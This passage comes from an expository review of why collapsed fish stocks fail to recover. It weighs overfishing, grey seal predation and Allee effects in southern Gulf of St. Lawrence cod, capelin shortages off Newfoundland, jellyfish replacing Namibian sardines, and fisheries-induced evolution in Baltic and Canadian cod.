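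Researchers disagree more about whether the world's fisheries are rebuilding. In 2020 a team led by Ray Hilborn reported that scientifically assessed stocks had on average risen above their target size. Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021), in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, showed that this result depends on the averaging method. They tried five methods, some of which give more weight to large stocks or large catches, and two definitions of the target. In six of the ten combinations, the average stock met the target for both size and fishing pressure.

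The counts of individual stocks are more useful here than the averages. The share of stocks that were fished too hard fell from 59% in 1989 to 40% in 2016. The share below their target size did not peak until 2007, at 57%, and had fallen only to 48% by 2016. Such a lag would be expected if stocks need years to respond to lighter fishing. Also, because 40% of stocks were still fished too hard in 2016, continued overfishing was enough to explain why many stocks remained depleted.

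Late or insufficient cuts in fishing may not explain every failure to recover. By the measures Britten and colleagues used, up to 46% of assessed stocks shrank over the most recent ten years of data, while fishing pressure rose on at most 29%. Some of the shrinking stocks were probably under steady but excessive fishing pressure, some may have been large enough to shrink without becoming depleted, and others may have declined for reasons other than fishing. Assessed stocks tend to be better managed than the rest, so the worldwide picture is probably worse.

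### Reopening the southern Gulf of St. Lawrence

The Canadian government reopened the cod fishery in the southern Gulf of St. Lawrence, around Prince Edward Island, too soon. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Southern Gulf of St. Lawrence, NAFO Division 4T-4Vn (November-April), Atlantic Cod* (2024) describes the stock's history. The spawning stock reached 370,000 tonnes in 1981, then collapsed between about 1987 and 1993. The government closed the fishery in September 1993, with 102,000 tonnes left. Northern cod fell much further, to 10,000 tonnes. For a few years the closure seemed to work, and by 1997 the southern Gulf stock had grown to 120,000 tonnes.

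That is a gain of about 4,500 tonnes a year. In 1998 the government allowed a small trial fishery with a quota of 3,000 tonnes, and in 1999 it reopened the main fishery with a quota of 6,000. The new quota was only 5% of the spawning stock, but it was more than the stock had gained each year while the fishery was closed, and the stock began to decline again.

The government closed the fishery again in 2003, then reopened it in 2004 with a quota of 3,000 tonnes. It raised the quota to 4,000 tonnes for 2005 and 2006, then cut it to 2,000 tonnes for 2007 and 2008. When it closed the fishery for the third time, in 2009, only 36,000 tonnes of spawning fish remained. Hutchings and Reynolds had warned in 2004 that governments tend to reopen closed fisheries at the first sign of growth, often under economic pressure, instead of waiting for the stock to reach a target.

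A target would have helped only if it had been high enough. In 2003 scientists set the stock's limit reference point at 80,000 tonnes, well below the stock's size in 1997. They have since raised the limit to 210,000 tonnes. By the newer limit, the cod were in the critical zone throughout the first closure, and the government should not have reopened the fishery.

| Period | Main cod fishery | Spawning stock at start and end (tonnes) | Average change per year |
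|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1997 | Closed | 102,000 to 120,000 | +4% |
| 1997–2009 | Open in most years | 120,000 to 36,000 | −10% |
| 2009–2016 | Closed | 36,000 to 27,000 | −4% |
| 2016–2023 | Closed | 27,000 to 12,000 | −11% |

The first three rows fit the view well. The stock grew when the fishery closed, shrank when it reopened, and shrank more slowly after it closed again. The annual rate of decline was about six percentage points lower after 2009, close to the roughly 5% of the spawning stock that boats had been taking.

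### A decline that continued without fishing

But even during the reopenings, catches account for less than half of the loss. The spawning stock shrank by 84,000 tonnes between 1997 and 2009. Boats landed about 39,000 tonnes between 1998 and 2008, assuming the quota stayed at 6,000 tonnes from 1999 to 2002 and they caught all of it. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of fishing because it leaves out the young that the landed fish would have produced, but it suggests that natural deaths were already removing more than growth and reproduction added.

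The decline in the last row of the table is much harder to blame on fishing. From 2016 to 2022, reported landings averaged 79 tonnes a year, mostly from boats fishing for other species and from small recreational, scientific and Indigenous fisheries. They totalled 553 tonnes over the seven years, while the spawning stock shrank by 15,000 tonnes. For fishing to account for that loss, unreported catches would have to be at least 26 times the reported ones. Nothing in the assessment points to that much unreported fishing.

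The assessment attributes the problem to natural mortality instead. Among cod aged five and older, the natural mortality rate has risen from about 0.2 early in the record to more than 0.8. Natural causes now kill at least 55% of these fish each year, up from about 18%. Fisheries and Oceans Canada considers grey seals the most probable cause of the increase. If current conditions persist, it estimates a 97% chance that the stock will fall below 1,000 tonnes within 50 years, even with no fishing.

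Other stocks are exceptions too. Keith and colleagues estimated that three Canadian cod stocks, when at 40% of their largest recorded size, would have shrunk even without fishing: the southern Gulf stock by 1.5% a year, the northern Gulf stock by 5% and the Newfoundland stock by 11%. Simple growth models predict healthy growth at that size.

Jean-Jacques Maguire, in a paper for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, generalized too far from the failure of North Atlantic cod and similar fish to recover under little or no fishing. He took it as a sign that people have limited power to rebuild stocks, but many stocks elsewhere have grown when fishing fell. *Fishing under low productivity conditions is further delaying recovery of Northwest Atlantic cod* (2006) is more moderate. It attributes the cod's depletion mainly to excessive fishing, and its title describes later fishing as further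 delaying a recovery that low productivity was already slowing. The southern Gulf fits this account best. A catch of 5% a year was enough to erase the stock's 4% growth in the mid-1990s, though it would hardly matter to a stock that could grow by 20%.

The argument that fishing was cut too late is harder to dismiss than the argument that it was cut too little. Seals might have taken a much smaller share of the southern Gulf cod if there had been more cod when the seals multiplied. If so, closing the fishery earlier, or not reopening it in 1999, might have prevented the stock's present decline. That depends on how much of the cod's high death rate is due to their scarcity.

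## The view that small numbers keep a population small

A fish stock can stay small after fishing stops if scarcity makes the fish die faster or breed less. This is the Allee effect, and it might explain why the southern Gulf cod kept declining while the fishery was closed. Biologists know of several ways scarcity could do this, but showing that it did so in a real stock is much harder, because other things, such as the number of predators, often change around the time of a collapse.

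### Too far apart to breed

The clearest cases are animals that barely move. White abalone, large sea snails found off California and Mexico, release their eggs and sperm into the water, and few eggs are fertilised unless a male and a female are within a few metres of each other. Divers took most of the abalone in the 1970s. California closed the fishery in 1996, but the survivors were so scattered that they produced almost no young, and biologists now breed the species in captivity.

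Queen conch, a Caribbean snail, mate in pairs, so one has to crawl to the other. In the Bahamas, Allan Stoner and Melody Ray-Culp found no mating where there were fewer than 56 adults per hectare, or about one for every 180 square metres.

Cod are less likely to have trouble finding mates when the stock is small, because they still gather in dense groups to spawn. If southern Gulf cod were having this trouble, each tonne of spawning fish should have produced fewer young as the stock collapsed. Turcotte, McDermid and Ricard (2024), in *Scientific Requirements for the Rebuilding Plan of Southern Gulf of St. Lawrence*, report that the number of young per tonne has stayed fairly stable since 1950, apart from a burst in the 1970s, and has recently been slightly above average.

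### Fewer adults to protect the young

Adult cod eat herring and other small fish, some of which eat cod eggs and larvae or compete with young cod for food. When fishing removes the adult cod, the small fish can multiply, and fewer young cod then survive to replace the adults. Carl Walters and James Kitchell proposed this mechanism in 2001. Hilborn and colleagues credit Walters and Kitchell's food-web models with showing how a stock could have more than one stable size, so that a stock pushed to low abundance could remain there.

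The burst of young cod in the 1970s seemed to support the idea, because it came just after the herring and mackerel stocks of the southern Gulf had collapsed. In 2000, Doug Swain and Alan Sinclair found that young cod had survived much better in years with fewer herring and mackerel. Turcotte and colleagues repeated the test with data up to 2016, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. It narrowly missed the usual cutoff of 0.05 (p = 0.062), so this result alone does not refute the idea. A stronger objection is that herring and mackerel have apparently stayed scarcer than they were in 1974 and 1975, yet cod have never again produced young at the rate they did in those years.

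Even if the mechanism is real, it cannot explain why the southern Gulf cod are not recovering now. The stock still produces a normal number of young for its size, but too many die as adults.

### Why the adult cod die

The fourfold rise in natural mortality among southern Gulf cod affects only fish aged five and older. Natural mortality among younger cod shows no long-term trend. Any explanation therefore has to account for why more large fish die while small ones survive about as well as before.

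A review led by Swain in 2011 compared the possible causes: unreported catches, emigration, disease, contaminants, parasites, poor body condition, earlier maturity and grey seals. Some of these probably mattered around the time of the collapse. If boats had failed to report 35% of their true catch in 1991, the missing fish would account for about a quarter of the deaths that scientists attributed to natural causes that year. But catches later became so small that even 50% underreporting would explain only 5% of such deaths in 2008. The cod were also in better condition by the late 1990s, but their death rate kept rising. Grey seals were the only one of these causes that still had support for later years.

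Grey seals in Atlantic Canada increased from about 8,000 in 1960 to 500,000 in 2014. In winter, southern Gulf cod crowd together off St. Paul's Island, in the strait between Cape Breton and Newfoundland. Male seals hunt there and eat mostly cod. Cod have also moved away from places with many seals into deeper water, where the food is poorer, so seals may also harm the cod they do not catch.

Other fish in the southern Gulf show the same pattern. Swain and Benoît (2015), in *Extreme increases in natural mortality prevent recovery of collapsed fish populations*, studied several depleted bottom-dwelling species. The fish still produced plenty of young, and boats caught very few fish, but the larger fish were dying at much higher rates than before. In some species the rates were typical of small, short-lived prey fish. Swain and Benoît proposed that the fish were in a predator pit, caused by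 their scarcity and the large and growing number of seals.

So many species share the pattern that a common cause, such as seals, is likely. The pattern is weaker evidence that scarcity keeps a population small, because some of the species became scarce only after the first group had collapsed. An increase in seals could have caused those later declines even if the fish were plentiful at first.

Scientists have disagreed about whether grey seals eat many adult cod. Early studies on the eastern Scotian Shelf, off Nova Scotia, identified prey from ear bones in seal droppings and concluded that almost all the cod seals ate were young. Later researchers objected that many of the samples came from around Sable Island, where young cod were unusually common. This method can also miss large prey if seals don't eat the head, and fishers often report seals biting out a cod's belly and leaving the head.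 In samples from the southern Gulf's wintering grounds, cod aged five and older made up 66–87% of the weight of cod that seals had eaten.

### Putting seals into the population model

Neuenhoff, Swain and colleagues (2019), in *Continued decline of a collapsed population of Atlantic cod*, tested whether seals could account for the deaths. They first estimated the natural mortality of adult cod for each year from 1971 to 2010 without assuming any cause. They then built a second model that divided these deaths between seals and everything else. In this model, the number of adult cod that one seal eats in a year is

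q′N / (1 + q′(A + Nw)/Cmax),

where N is the number of adult cod, w is their average weight, A is the effective amount of other prey, q′ is the rate at which a seal encounters cod, and Cmax is the most that a seal can eat in a year, which they set at 2 tonnes. Ecologists call this a type II functional response. A seal eats more cod when there are more cod, but its intake levels off because it can only eat so much. Dividing the formula by N gives the share of the stock that one seal eats, and this share rises as cod become scarcer.

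The model was fitted so that the number of cod eaten was consistent with the number of seals, which other researchers had estimated separately from counts of pups. In the fitted model, as the number of adult cod fell from 440 million to 49 million, the share of them that each seal ate rose 3.4-fold. Mortality from seals averaged 0.08 a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, enough to kill 7.7% of the adults each year. By 2010 it was 0.66, enough to kill 48%. Seals contributed little to the original collapse, but they have caused most adult deaths since the late 1990s.

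The second model's estimates of total natural mortality closely matched those of the first. The match is limited evidence that seals caused the extra deaths, because Neuenhoff and colleagues assumed that deaths from other causes had returned to their early-1970s level by 2003. That left seals as the only possible explanation for any extra deaths after that year. The assumption is reasonable given Swain's review, but the model shows mainly that seals could have eaten enough cod to explain the deaths. The argument that they did depends partly on ruling out other causes.

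Whether the seals could have eaten enough cod depends on their diet. Adult cod made up 8% of the diet, by weight, in samples from near the shore in summer and 41% in samples from the wintering grounds. Neuenhoff and colleagues assumed an average of 20% for 2010. The seals that fed in the southern Gulf that year were equivalent to about 60,600 animals staying all year. If each ate 2 tonnes of fish a year and 20% of that was adult cod, they ate very roughly 24,000 tonnes, or half of the 49,000 tonnes of adult cod in the researchers' model estimate for 2010. At 8% they would have eaten a fifth of the cod, and at 41% they would have eaten all of it, so the winter figure cannot apply all year. The full model fitted almost as well with an average of 15% as with 20%, but it fitted poorly at 10% or less.

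### Scarce cod or plentiful seals

Hunters had severely reduced the grey seal herds by the late 1800s, and the herds' later growth is probably a recovery. If so, its cause lies outside the cod population, and it might have raised the cod's death rate however many cod there were. Neuenhoff and colleagues accept part of this objection. They distinguish a demographic Allee effect, which small numbers produce by themselves, from an emergent Allee effect, in which small numbers make a population more vulnerable to an outside change. They attribute much of the rise in cod deaths during the 1990s and 2000s to an emergent Allee effect.

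The table uses their inputs and the formula above to estimate roughly how much each factor matters. It assumes that seals always eat their fill and that the amount of other prey stays constant. The larger stock size, 735,000 tonnes, is what Neuenhoff and colleagues think the southern Gulf might have held before the mid-1800s. They based it on a reconstruction for the Scotian Shelf in 1852, so it is very uncertain.

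| Adult cod (tonnes) | Share eaten per year with 9,800 seals, as in 1971 | Share eaten per year with 60,600 seals, as in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 735,000 | 2% | 13% |
| 49,000 | 8% | 50% |

Cod die at the present rate because there are both more seals and fewer cod. The increase in seals multiplies the share of cod that seals eat by about six, and the decline in cod multiplies it by about four. A large cod stock could probably survive today's number of seals, and a small stock could probably have survived the number in 1971.

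The stock's history supports this conclusion. In the mid-1970s the spawning stock fell to about 120,000 tonnes, and by 1981 it had tripled to 370,000. In 1997 it was at 120,000 tonnes again, but it then shrank, even with quotas much smaller than any in the 1970s. If the cod's numbers alone determined their growth, the stock should have done about equally well both times. But in the 1970s there were far fewer seals, and unusually many young cod survived.

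The southern Gulf stock's Allee threshold therefore changes with the number of seals. Turcotte and colleagues say that the stock crossed its threshold in 1993, at 112,000 tonnes of spawning fish, but that figure reflects the number of seals at the time. Other herds that feed in the Gulf are still growing, so the threshold is probably higher now. The spawning stock was 12,000 tonnes in 2023. In principle, a large enough one-time increase would let it escape the predator pit, but it would have to reach at least nine times its 2023 size.

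The simulations by Kuparinen and Hutchings suggest that a much smaller rise in deaths than the southern Gulf's could block recovery. In their model, recovery nearly halted when mortality doubled, a rise of only 0.12 a year. The rise in the southern Gulf was more than 0.6, at least five times as large. But the simulations assume that scarcity raises mortality, so they show how much damage this would do, and the evidence that it happens has to come from observing seals and cod.

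### Whether fewer seals would save the stock

Neuenhoff and colleagues projected the southern Gulf cod stock a century ahead with no fishing, under four scenarios for the number of seals. They assumed that the survival of young cod and other conditions would stay as they had been in recent decades.

| Seals compared with 2014 | Chance of less than 1,000 tonnes of spawning cod | Chance of more than 80,000 tonnes after 100 years |
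|---|---|---|
| No change | 99% by 2051 | 0.2% |
| 25% fewer | 99% by 2082 | 0.7% |
| 50% fewer | 88% after 100 years | 4.2% |
| 65% fewer | 16% after 100 years | 23% |

The 80,000 tonnes in the last column was the stock's limit reference point until scientists raised it. Even with 65% fewer seals, the stock would probably still be shrinking slowly at the end of the century.

Fisheries and Oceans Canada later estimated a 97% chance that the stock would fall below 1,000 tonnes within 50 years, which is similar to the estimate in the first row. The stock has held roughly steady since 2020, after several better years for young cod, but the department expects the decline to resume because so many adults are still dying of natural causes.

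These forecasts depend on seals continuing to hunt cod as cod become rarer. If seals switched to other prey, the cod might survive at a very low level instead of dying out, and a study with finer-scale data has found signs of such switching. Neuenhoff and colleagues doubt that it would happen soon. Cod crowd together in winter and when they migrate or spawn. Crowding helps them find mates, but it also lets seals find dense groups of cod after the stock has become small, so cod may remain worth hunting.

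Killing seals might not work as well as the projections suggest. Seals also eat herring, so killing them might leave more herring to eat cod eggs and larvae, although herring fishing would probably limit the increase. Turcotte and colleagues also cite a 2024 modelling study by Steven Rossi and others, which found that giving the cod a chance to recover would require killing far more seals than hunters take now, probably enough to collapse the herd that breeds in the Gulf.

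Further limits on fishing would do little to help the cod recover. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Science Advice to Support the Rebuilding Plan for Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua)* (2024) found that catches of up to 200 tonnes a year had no visible effect on the stock's path, while 300 tonnes a year would leave it 10% smaller after ten years than no fishing would. Scientists tried various combinations of natural mortality and numbers of young, and none gave the stock a 75% chance of exceeding its limit within 40 years. The department's *Rebuilding plan* (2024) therefore sets no date for recovery. It cuts the allowance for cod bycatch by 5 tonnes a year, and is meant to keep enough cod alive that the stock could rebuild if conditions improved.

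### A test off southern Newfoundland

In the southern Gulf, the Allee effect seems to work through adult deaths. Perälä and colleagues looked for one in reproduction, using estimates of spawning stock and young fish for the cod off southern Newfoundland from 1959 to 2017. They compared four curves that relate the number of young to the size of the spawning stock. In two of them, the standard Beverton–Holt and Ricker curves, each tonne of spawners always produces more young as the stock shrinks. The other two also allow the opposite. One of these is the Saila–Lorda curve:

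R = k (S/Sₖ)ᶜ e^(c(1 − S/Sₖ))

Here S is the spawning stock, R is the expected number of young, k is the largest number of young the stock can produce, and Sₖ is the stock size that produces it. When the stock is small, R is roughly proportional to Sᶜ. If c = 1, the formula is the Ricker curve, and halving a very small stock halves the number of young. If c = 2, halving the stock cuts the number of young to about a quarter, so each remaining tonne of spawners produces half as many as before. The formula gives an Allee effect whenever c is above 1.

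Perälä and colleagues fitted the curves to the data for 1959 alone, then added one year at a time. For the first several years, when the stock was large, they could hardly tell whether c was above 1. The estimated probability that it was rose as the stock declined, passing 90% after 1976 and soon reaching practically 100%. The two standard curves also fitted worse and worse from the mid-1970s on.

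They placed the Allee threshold at the point where the curve stops getting steeper. On the Saila–Lorda curve, this was 90,400 tonnes of spawning fish (95% interval 70,300 to 109,600), or 46% of the largest spawning stock on record. On the other flexible curve, it was 86,200 tonnes. The number of young per tonne of spawners starts to fall at a somewhat larger stock size. If reproduction alone determined growth, the threshold as defined earlier, where growth per head begins to fall, would therefore be higher.

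These figures understate the uncertainty about where the threshold lies. Perälä and colleagues used a Bayesian method, which requires choosing a range of plausible values, called a prior, before looking at the data. Their priors set upper bounds on k and Sₖ. When they halved those bounds, the threshold from the Saila–Lorda curve fell to 65,400 tonnes, with an interval of 56,800 to 73,200 that barely overlaps the first one. The estimated threshold depends on where the curve peaks, which the data evidently do not determine. The conclusion that c is above 1 hardly changed.

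A bigger problem is that all four curves assume the size of the spawning stock is the only lasting influence on the number of young. D. J. Gilbert argued in 1997 that the number of young often determines the size of the spawning stock instead. If the sea becomes less suitable for young fish, fewer survive, and the spawning stock shrinks some years later. The data then show few young at small stock sizes, even though the small stock did not cause the shortage. Southern Newfoundland cod have produced few young since the early 1990s, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Subdivision 3Ps Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2025* (2026) also reports warmer water and signs of food shortage there. The data from the 1970s help because they show the pattern in an earlier period, but two low periods in one stock are limited evidence.

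The same assessment lowered the estimates of the spawning stock since the early 1990s, because earlier estimates had used the weights of offshore cod, which are larger than cod near the coast. By itself, this correction means each tonne of spawners produced more young than Perälä and colleagues thought, which weakens the case for an Allee effect in those years.

Small numbers also did not stop this stock from growing in the 1990s. Its spawning stock grew from about 35,000 tonnes in 1993, well below any of the estimated thresholds, to above 66,000 tonnes in 1995, while the fishery was closed. Most of the cod that joined the spawning stock in those two years had hatched before the low point, so the growth is little evidence of how well the stock reproduces at small numbers. But it does suggest that the stock was not yet so small that it had to keep shrinking.

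### Few data from very small stocks

Broader searches have found little sign of Allee effects in fish. In 2012, David Keith and Jeffrey Hutchings looked at how many young fish each species produced when its spawning stock was at its lowest recorded size. They found strong evidence of an Allee effect in only one of 104 species and weak evidence in three others. A 2017 study by Perälä and Kuparinen, however, found the effect in four of nine herring populations.

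Hilborn and colleagues ran two sets of tests for Allee effects in depleted stocks. The first used the number of young, and the second used surplus production, which also reflects adult deaths and so should detect a predator pit. They found a statistically significant Allee effect in two of 113 stocks in the first set and four of 109 in the second. With the usual 5% cutoff, chance alone would produce five or six in each.

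These results are strong evidence against large Allee effects in most fish at moderately low numbers. If most stocks had a threshold near half of their largest recorded size, as Perälä and colleagues estimate for southern Newfoundland, these tests should have found many more cases. The results are much weaker evidence about very small stocks. In the mating model that Hilborn and colleagues used, if half of the females find a mate when the stock is at 4% of its largest size, then 97% find one at 20%, 82% at 10%, and 16% at 1%. The number of young can vary several-fold from year to year for other reasons, so a loss of 3% or even 18% would be very hard to detect. To test for the effect in very small stocks, scientists would need many observations from stocks below about 5% of their largest size, and they have few.

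Such observations are scarce partly because most fisheries do not push stocks that low. Only 26 of the 128 data sets in an earlier study offered a good chance of detecting an Allee effect. The worst cases may also be missing from the data, because stocks fished out long ago seldom have modern assessments. Once a fishery closes, scientists also lose the catch samples they would have used to determine the age and size of the remaining fish. In the southern Gulf, two surveys run with the fishing industry have ended as well, leaving one yearly research survey to track the stock.

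The existing observations are also less informative than their number suggests. A stock that stays collapsed for 20 years provides 20 data points, but they all come from one collapse and often from one set of ocean conditions. The figures are also estimates from population models, many of which assume that a stock follows a standard curve without an Allee effect, and this could hide a real one. Hilborn and colleagues checked for this by repeating one of their analyses on 24 European stocks whose models do not make that assumption, and got much the same result.

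Their main estimates also combine data across stocks. This is sensible when the data for each stock are poor, but it pulls the estimates for unusual stocks toward the average. For a few stocks, the best estimate from that stock's data alone implied a strong Allee effect, but a weak one fitted almost as well, so the combined analysis gave the strong effect little weight. The combined analysis can therefore show that Allee effects are uncommon, but not that any particular stock lacks one.

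Managers have to decide how low to let a stock fall before they have good data. Off southern Newfoundland, clear evidence of an Allee effect appeared only after the stock had become small, and the same is likely true elsewhere. A stock has probably crossed its threshold by the time scientists can estimate that threshold with any confidence.

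## The view that the ecosystem or the fish had changed

A stock can also stay small because its surroundings or the fish themselves have changed since it was large. Its prey may have collapsed, other species may have taken its place in the food web, or decades of fishing may have favoured slow-growing fish. Such a stock either recovers only when conditions improve or stabilises at a lower level.

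### Capelin and the cold years

Northern cod depend heavily on capelin, which feed on tiny drifting animals called zooplankton. The annual spring sonar estimate of capelin fell from 6 million tonnes in the late 1980s to less than 150,000 tonnes in 1991, then averaged 250,000 tonnes over the next three decades, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada.

The water off Newfoundland was extremely cold at the time. Buren, Koen-Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *Bottom-Up Regulation of Capelin, a Keystone Forage Species*, found that seasonal sea ice and a lasting shift in the ecosystem together explained the capelin's biomass and spawning time well. Sea ice affects the timing of the spring plankton bloom, which feeds the zooplankton that capelin eat.

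The federal assessment model for cod estimates natural mortality separately for each year and age. It uses capelin data to help predict that mortality, so a drop in capelin raises the expected death rate of cod. The order of events in the early 1990s fits this link. Capelin collapsed in 1990–91, and the natural mortality of cod aged five and older then rose from below 0.4 to its peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. The surviving cod were thinner and smaller for their age, as hungry fish would be.

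A shortage of capelin, which cod eat, explains the crash better than the ten years that followed. In the late 1980s there were roughly 7 tonnes of capelin for every tonne of spawning cod, and by the start of 1992 there was less than half a tonne. But cod then declined so far that by 1995, even with capelin at their low post-collapse average, there were about 25 tonnes of capelin for each tonne of cod. This is a crude measure, because seals, seabirds and other fish also eat capelin, and cod have more trouble finding capelin when they are thinly spread. Still, it is hard to see why a shortage of capelin alone would have held back so few cod. Fisheries and Oceans Canada attributes most of the cod's natural mortality since 2010 to the effect of capelin, but says scientists do not fully understand what drives the largest changes.

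The match is closer in recent years. The table combines the late-1980s and 1991 figures with later ones from Fisheries and Oceans Canada, including its *Stock Assessment of Divisions 2J+3KL Capelin to 2025* (2026).

| Years | Capelin index (tonnes) | Northern cod |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s | 6,000,000 | Large stock |
| 1991 | Under 150,000 | Collapsing |
| 2013–14 | Similar to 2024 | Growing |
| 2018–23 | 286,000 (median) | Little or no growth |
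| 2024 | 647,000 | Starting to grow again |
| 2025 | 766,000 | Growing |

A warm phase that began around 2020 has probably helped both cod and capelin. Plankton blooms have come early, which favours the small crustaceans that many fish eat, and zooplankton have increased since the early to mid-2010s. The cod model uses capelin data, so its mortality estimates are not fully independent evidence that capelin matter to cod. But scientists have also found more capelin in the stomachs of cod and other predators, and the cod's body condition has improved to about average.

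The 2025 capelin index is still only about 13% of its late-1980s level. It is nearly five times the limit reference point (LRP) for capelin, but that limit, 155,000 tonnes, is less than 3% of the late-1980s level. Fisheries and Oceans Canada changed the capelin limit after revising the one for cod.

Nobody predicted the increase in capelin. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Assessment of 2J3KL Capelin in 2020* called the stock's prospects poor after 30 years without sustained growth, and warned that the shortage was holding back cod. The department later expected the 2024 capelin index to be similar to 2023's or slightly lower. FFAW-Unifor, the fish harvesters' union, complained in *Positive Outlook for Capelin in Latest Stock Assessment* (2026) that the forecasts had been much too low. If scientists cannot predict capelin a year ahead, they cannot be very confident about how long conditions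 will stay good for cod.

Some researchers have questioned whether capelin collapsed at all. Frank, Petrie and colleagues (2016) point out in *Anomalous ecosystem dynamics following the apparent collapse of a keystone forage species* that in most of the northwest Atlantic, the prey of cod and other bottom fish boomed after those predators collapsed. A sudden fall in Newfoundland's capelin at the same time would be a strange exception, and the sonar survey might have missed the fish. In *The collapse and continued low productivity of a keystone forage fish species*, Buren, Murphy and colleagues (2019) checked this against trawl and aerial surveys, counts of larvae, and the diets and behaviour of predators, and concluded that the collapse was real. Their case is strong because a change in where capelin swim in spring would not affect all these records in the same way.

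Cold water also seems to have harmed cod in the northern Gulf of St. Lawrence, where a deep layer was colder than normal from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. In the model in *Forecasting the Major Influences of Predation and Environment on Cod Recovery*, cold water makes cod thinner, and thin cod die at a higher rate. The paper attributes most of the collapse to heavy fishing combined with these poor conditions. In its projections to 2040, the stock would probably remain endangered in cooler water under the fishing rules of the time. Even in warmer water, the stock would recover only partly, and only with much less fishing and fewer seals.

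### Jellyfish in place of sardines

A food web can also reorganise around the species that remain. The best-known case is off Namibia, where boats caught about 1.4 million tonnes of sardines in 1968 and the stock collapsed within a few years. Jellyfish and a small fish called the bearded goby now fill much of the sardine's former role in the food web. A 2003 survey, reported by Christopher Lynam and colleagues, estimated that the area held 12.2 million tonnes of jellyfish and 3.6 million tonnes of fish.

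Sardines and jellyfish both eat plankton, so catching the sardines leaves more food for the jellyfish. Jellyfish also eat fish eggs and larvae. Together, these effects could keep sardines scarce long after fishing stops. Gobies do well in the new system. Anne Utne-Palm and colleagues reported in 2010 that gobies eat jellyfish and rest by day on mud with too little oxygen for most of their predators. Hake and other animals eat the gobies, which means much of the food web can continue without sardines.

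Large cuts in fishing have not restored the sardines. Catches after the 1970s were a small fraction of the 1968 peak. The stock grew for a while around 1990, then shrank again in the mid-1990s, when warm and oxygen-poor water spread along the coast. Namibia banned sardine fishing in 2018, but the stock was still depleted several years later.

Something other than jellyfish may be keeping the sardines scarce. Boats kept catching sardines in nearly every year between the collapse and the ban, which may have been enough to keep the stock small. Nobody surveyed jellyfish systematically before the collapse, so their increase is hard to measure. The sardines' partial recovery around 1990 also suggests that jellyfish do not always prevent the stock from growing. A few more years without fishing would better test whether jellyfish are holding the sardines down, particularly if the water stays cool.

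### Fish that breed young and stay small

Fishing can also change the fish through evolution. Nets mostly take larger fish, so a cod that grows slowly or breeds early is more likely to reproduce before a boat catches it. A cod that waits until age seven to breed is larger and can lay more eggs than one that starts at four, but it has to survive three more years. With a natural mortality of 0.2 and no fishing, 55% of four-year-olds live to seven. If boats add a fishing mortality of 0.8, only 5% do, so few of the cod that wait ever breed. If the tendency to wait is inherited, it becomes rarer with each generation.

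When fishing stops, natural selection again favors fish that breed later, but the old traits may take many generations to return. Biologists call this lag a "Darwinian debt". In the meantime, the stock consists of smaller fish that lay fewer eggs. But these fish also breed earlier, so each generation replaces itself sooner, and evolution does not always slow a recovery.

It is hard to show that a change in size is genetic, because fish also grow more slowly when they are hungry, crowded or short of oxygen, and these effects can fade once conditions improve. Experiments show that size-selective fishing can change genes quickly. In *Size-selective harvesting drives genomic shifts in a harvested population*, Sadler, Sävilammi and colleagues (2024) found differences across the genomes of zebrafish after five generations of such fishing. The evidence from wild fish is more ambiguous. *Recent Polygenic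 Adaptation in Heavily Fished Malawi Cichlids* reports hundreds of signs of recent selection in a lake fish that now matures at a much smaller size, but some may reflect the species' longer adaptation to a shallow, murky lake.

### Eastern Baltic cod

Some of the strongest evidence for this kind of evolution in cod comes from the eastern Baltic. Boats there caught as much as 400,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1980s, and fishing mortality was typically two to three times the sustainable level. Han, Brennan and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic evidence for fisheries-induced evolution in Eastern Baltic cod*, studied 154 cod that research ships had caught between 1996 and 2019. They worked out each fish's age and growth from chemical bands in its ear bones. The size at which growth would level off fell by 48% on the ear-bone scale, and from about 115 cm to 54 cm in body length.

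Han and colleagues then looked for genetic variants associated with growth. No single variant passed the usual statistical test, which is common for traits that depend on many genes and for samples this small. The researchers therefore tested the 336 variants with the strongest association as a group. The frequencies of these variants had moved in a consistent direction over time, far more than in any of 1,000 randomly chosen sets. The variants also overlapped, more often than chance would predict, with the parts of the genome that differed most between 1996 and 2019.

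This is good evidence that selection acted on genes related to growth, but not that fishing caused the selection. Oxygen in the deep Baltic has been declining since the 1930s, and cod that spend more time in oxygen-poor water grow more slowly. The surface water also warmed by about 1.5°C during the study, but Han and colleagues estimate that this would shrink the fish by only 6%. They doubt that low oxygen explains the rest, because growth in the first year of life did not change. That argument assumes that young and old cod live in equally oxygen-poor water. Fishing alone also does not easily explain the longer record, in which growth increased from the 1960s to the 1980s before it declined. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they have not definitively linked the genetic changes to fishing.

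The stock has not recovered since the authorities banned targeted fishing in 2019. The length at which half the cod are mature has fallen from 40 cm to 20 cm. Only one of the three main spawning grounds is still usable, because the water in the others has too little oxygen.

*Could Seals Prevent Cod Recovery in the Baltic Sea?* (MacKenzie, Eero and Ojaveer, 2011) projected that with moderate fishing the spawning stock would climb to about 600,000 tonnes and level off after 2020–2030. More seals would lower this to 470,000 tonnes. If the water became 15% less salty, which makes it harder for cod eggs to survive, the stock would reach only about 200,000 tonnes even without more seals. Eight years later the fishery closed because the stock was in such poor shape. The projections had assumed that the cod's weight at each age, their age of maturity and their natural deaths from causes other than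 seals would stay constant. Weight and maturity have since changed for the worse, whether through evolution or poor conditions.

### The genes of Canadian cod

Canadian cod also began to mature younger, and in 2004 Esben Olsen and colleagues interpreted the trend in northern cod as a sign of rapid evolution before the collapse. Doug Swain and colleagues later argued similarly that southern Gulf cod had evolved to grow more slowly. They measured length at age four, before most fish had faced much fishing, and allowed for temperature and crowding. Heino, Baulier and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution of growth in Gulf of St Lawrence cod?*, praised this design for avoiding some of the usual errors.

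Cod genomes provide evidence against a large, irreversible genetic change. Pinsky and colleagues (2021), in *Genomic stability through time despite decades of exploitation in cod*, compared old and recent samples from Canada and Norway and found no gene variant that had spread rapidly under strong selection. The cod had also kept most of their genetic diversity, so their former traits could return if the stocks recovered. But the study could have missed small changes across many genes.

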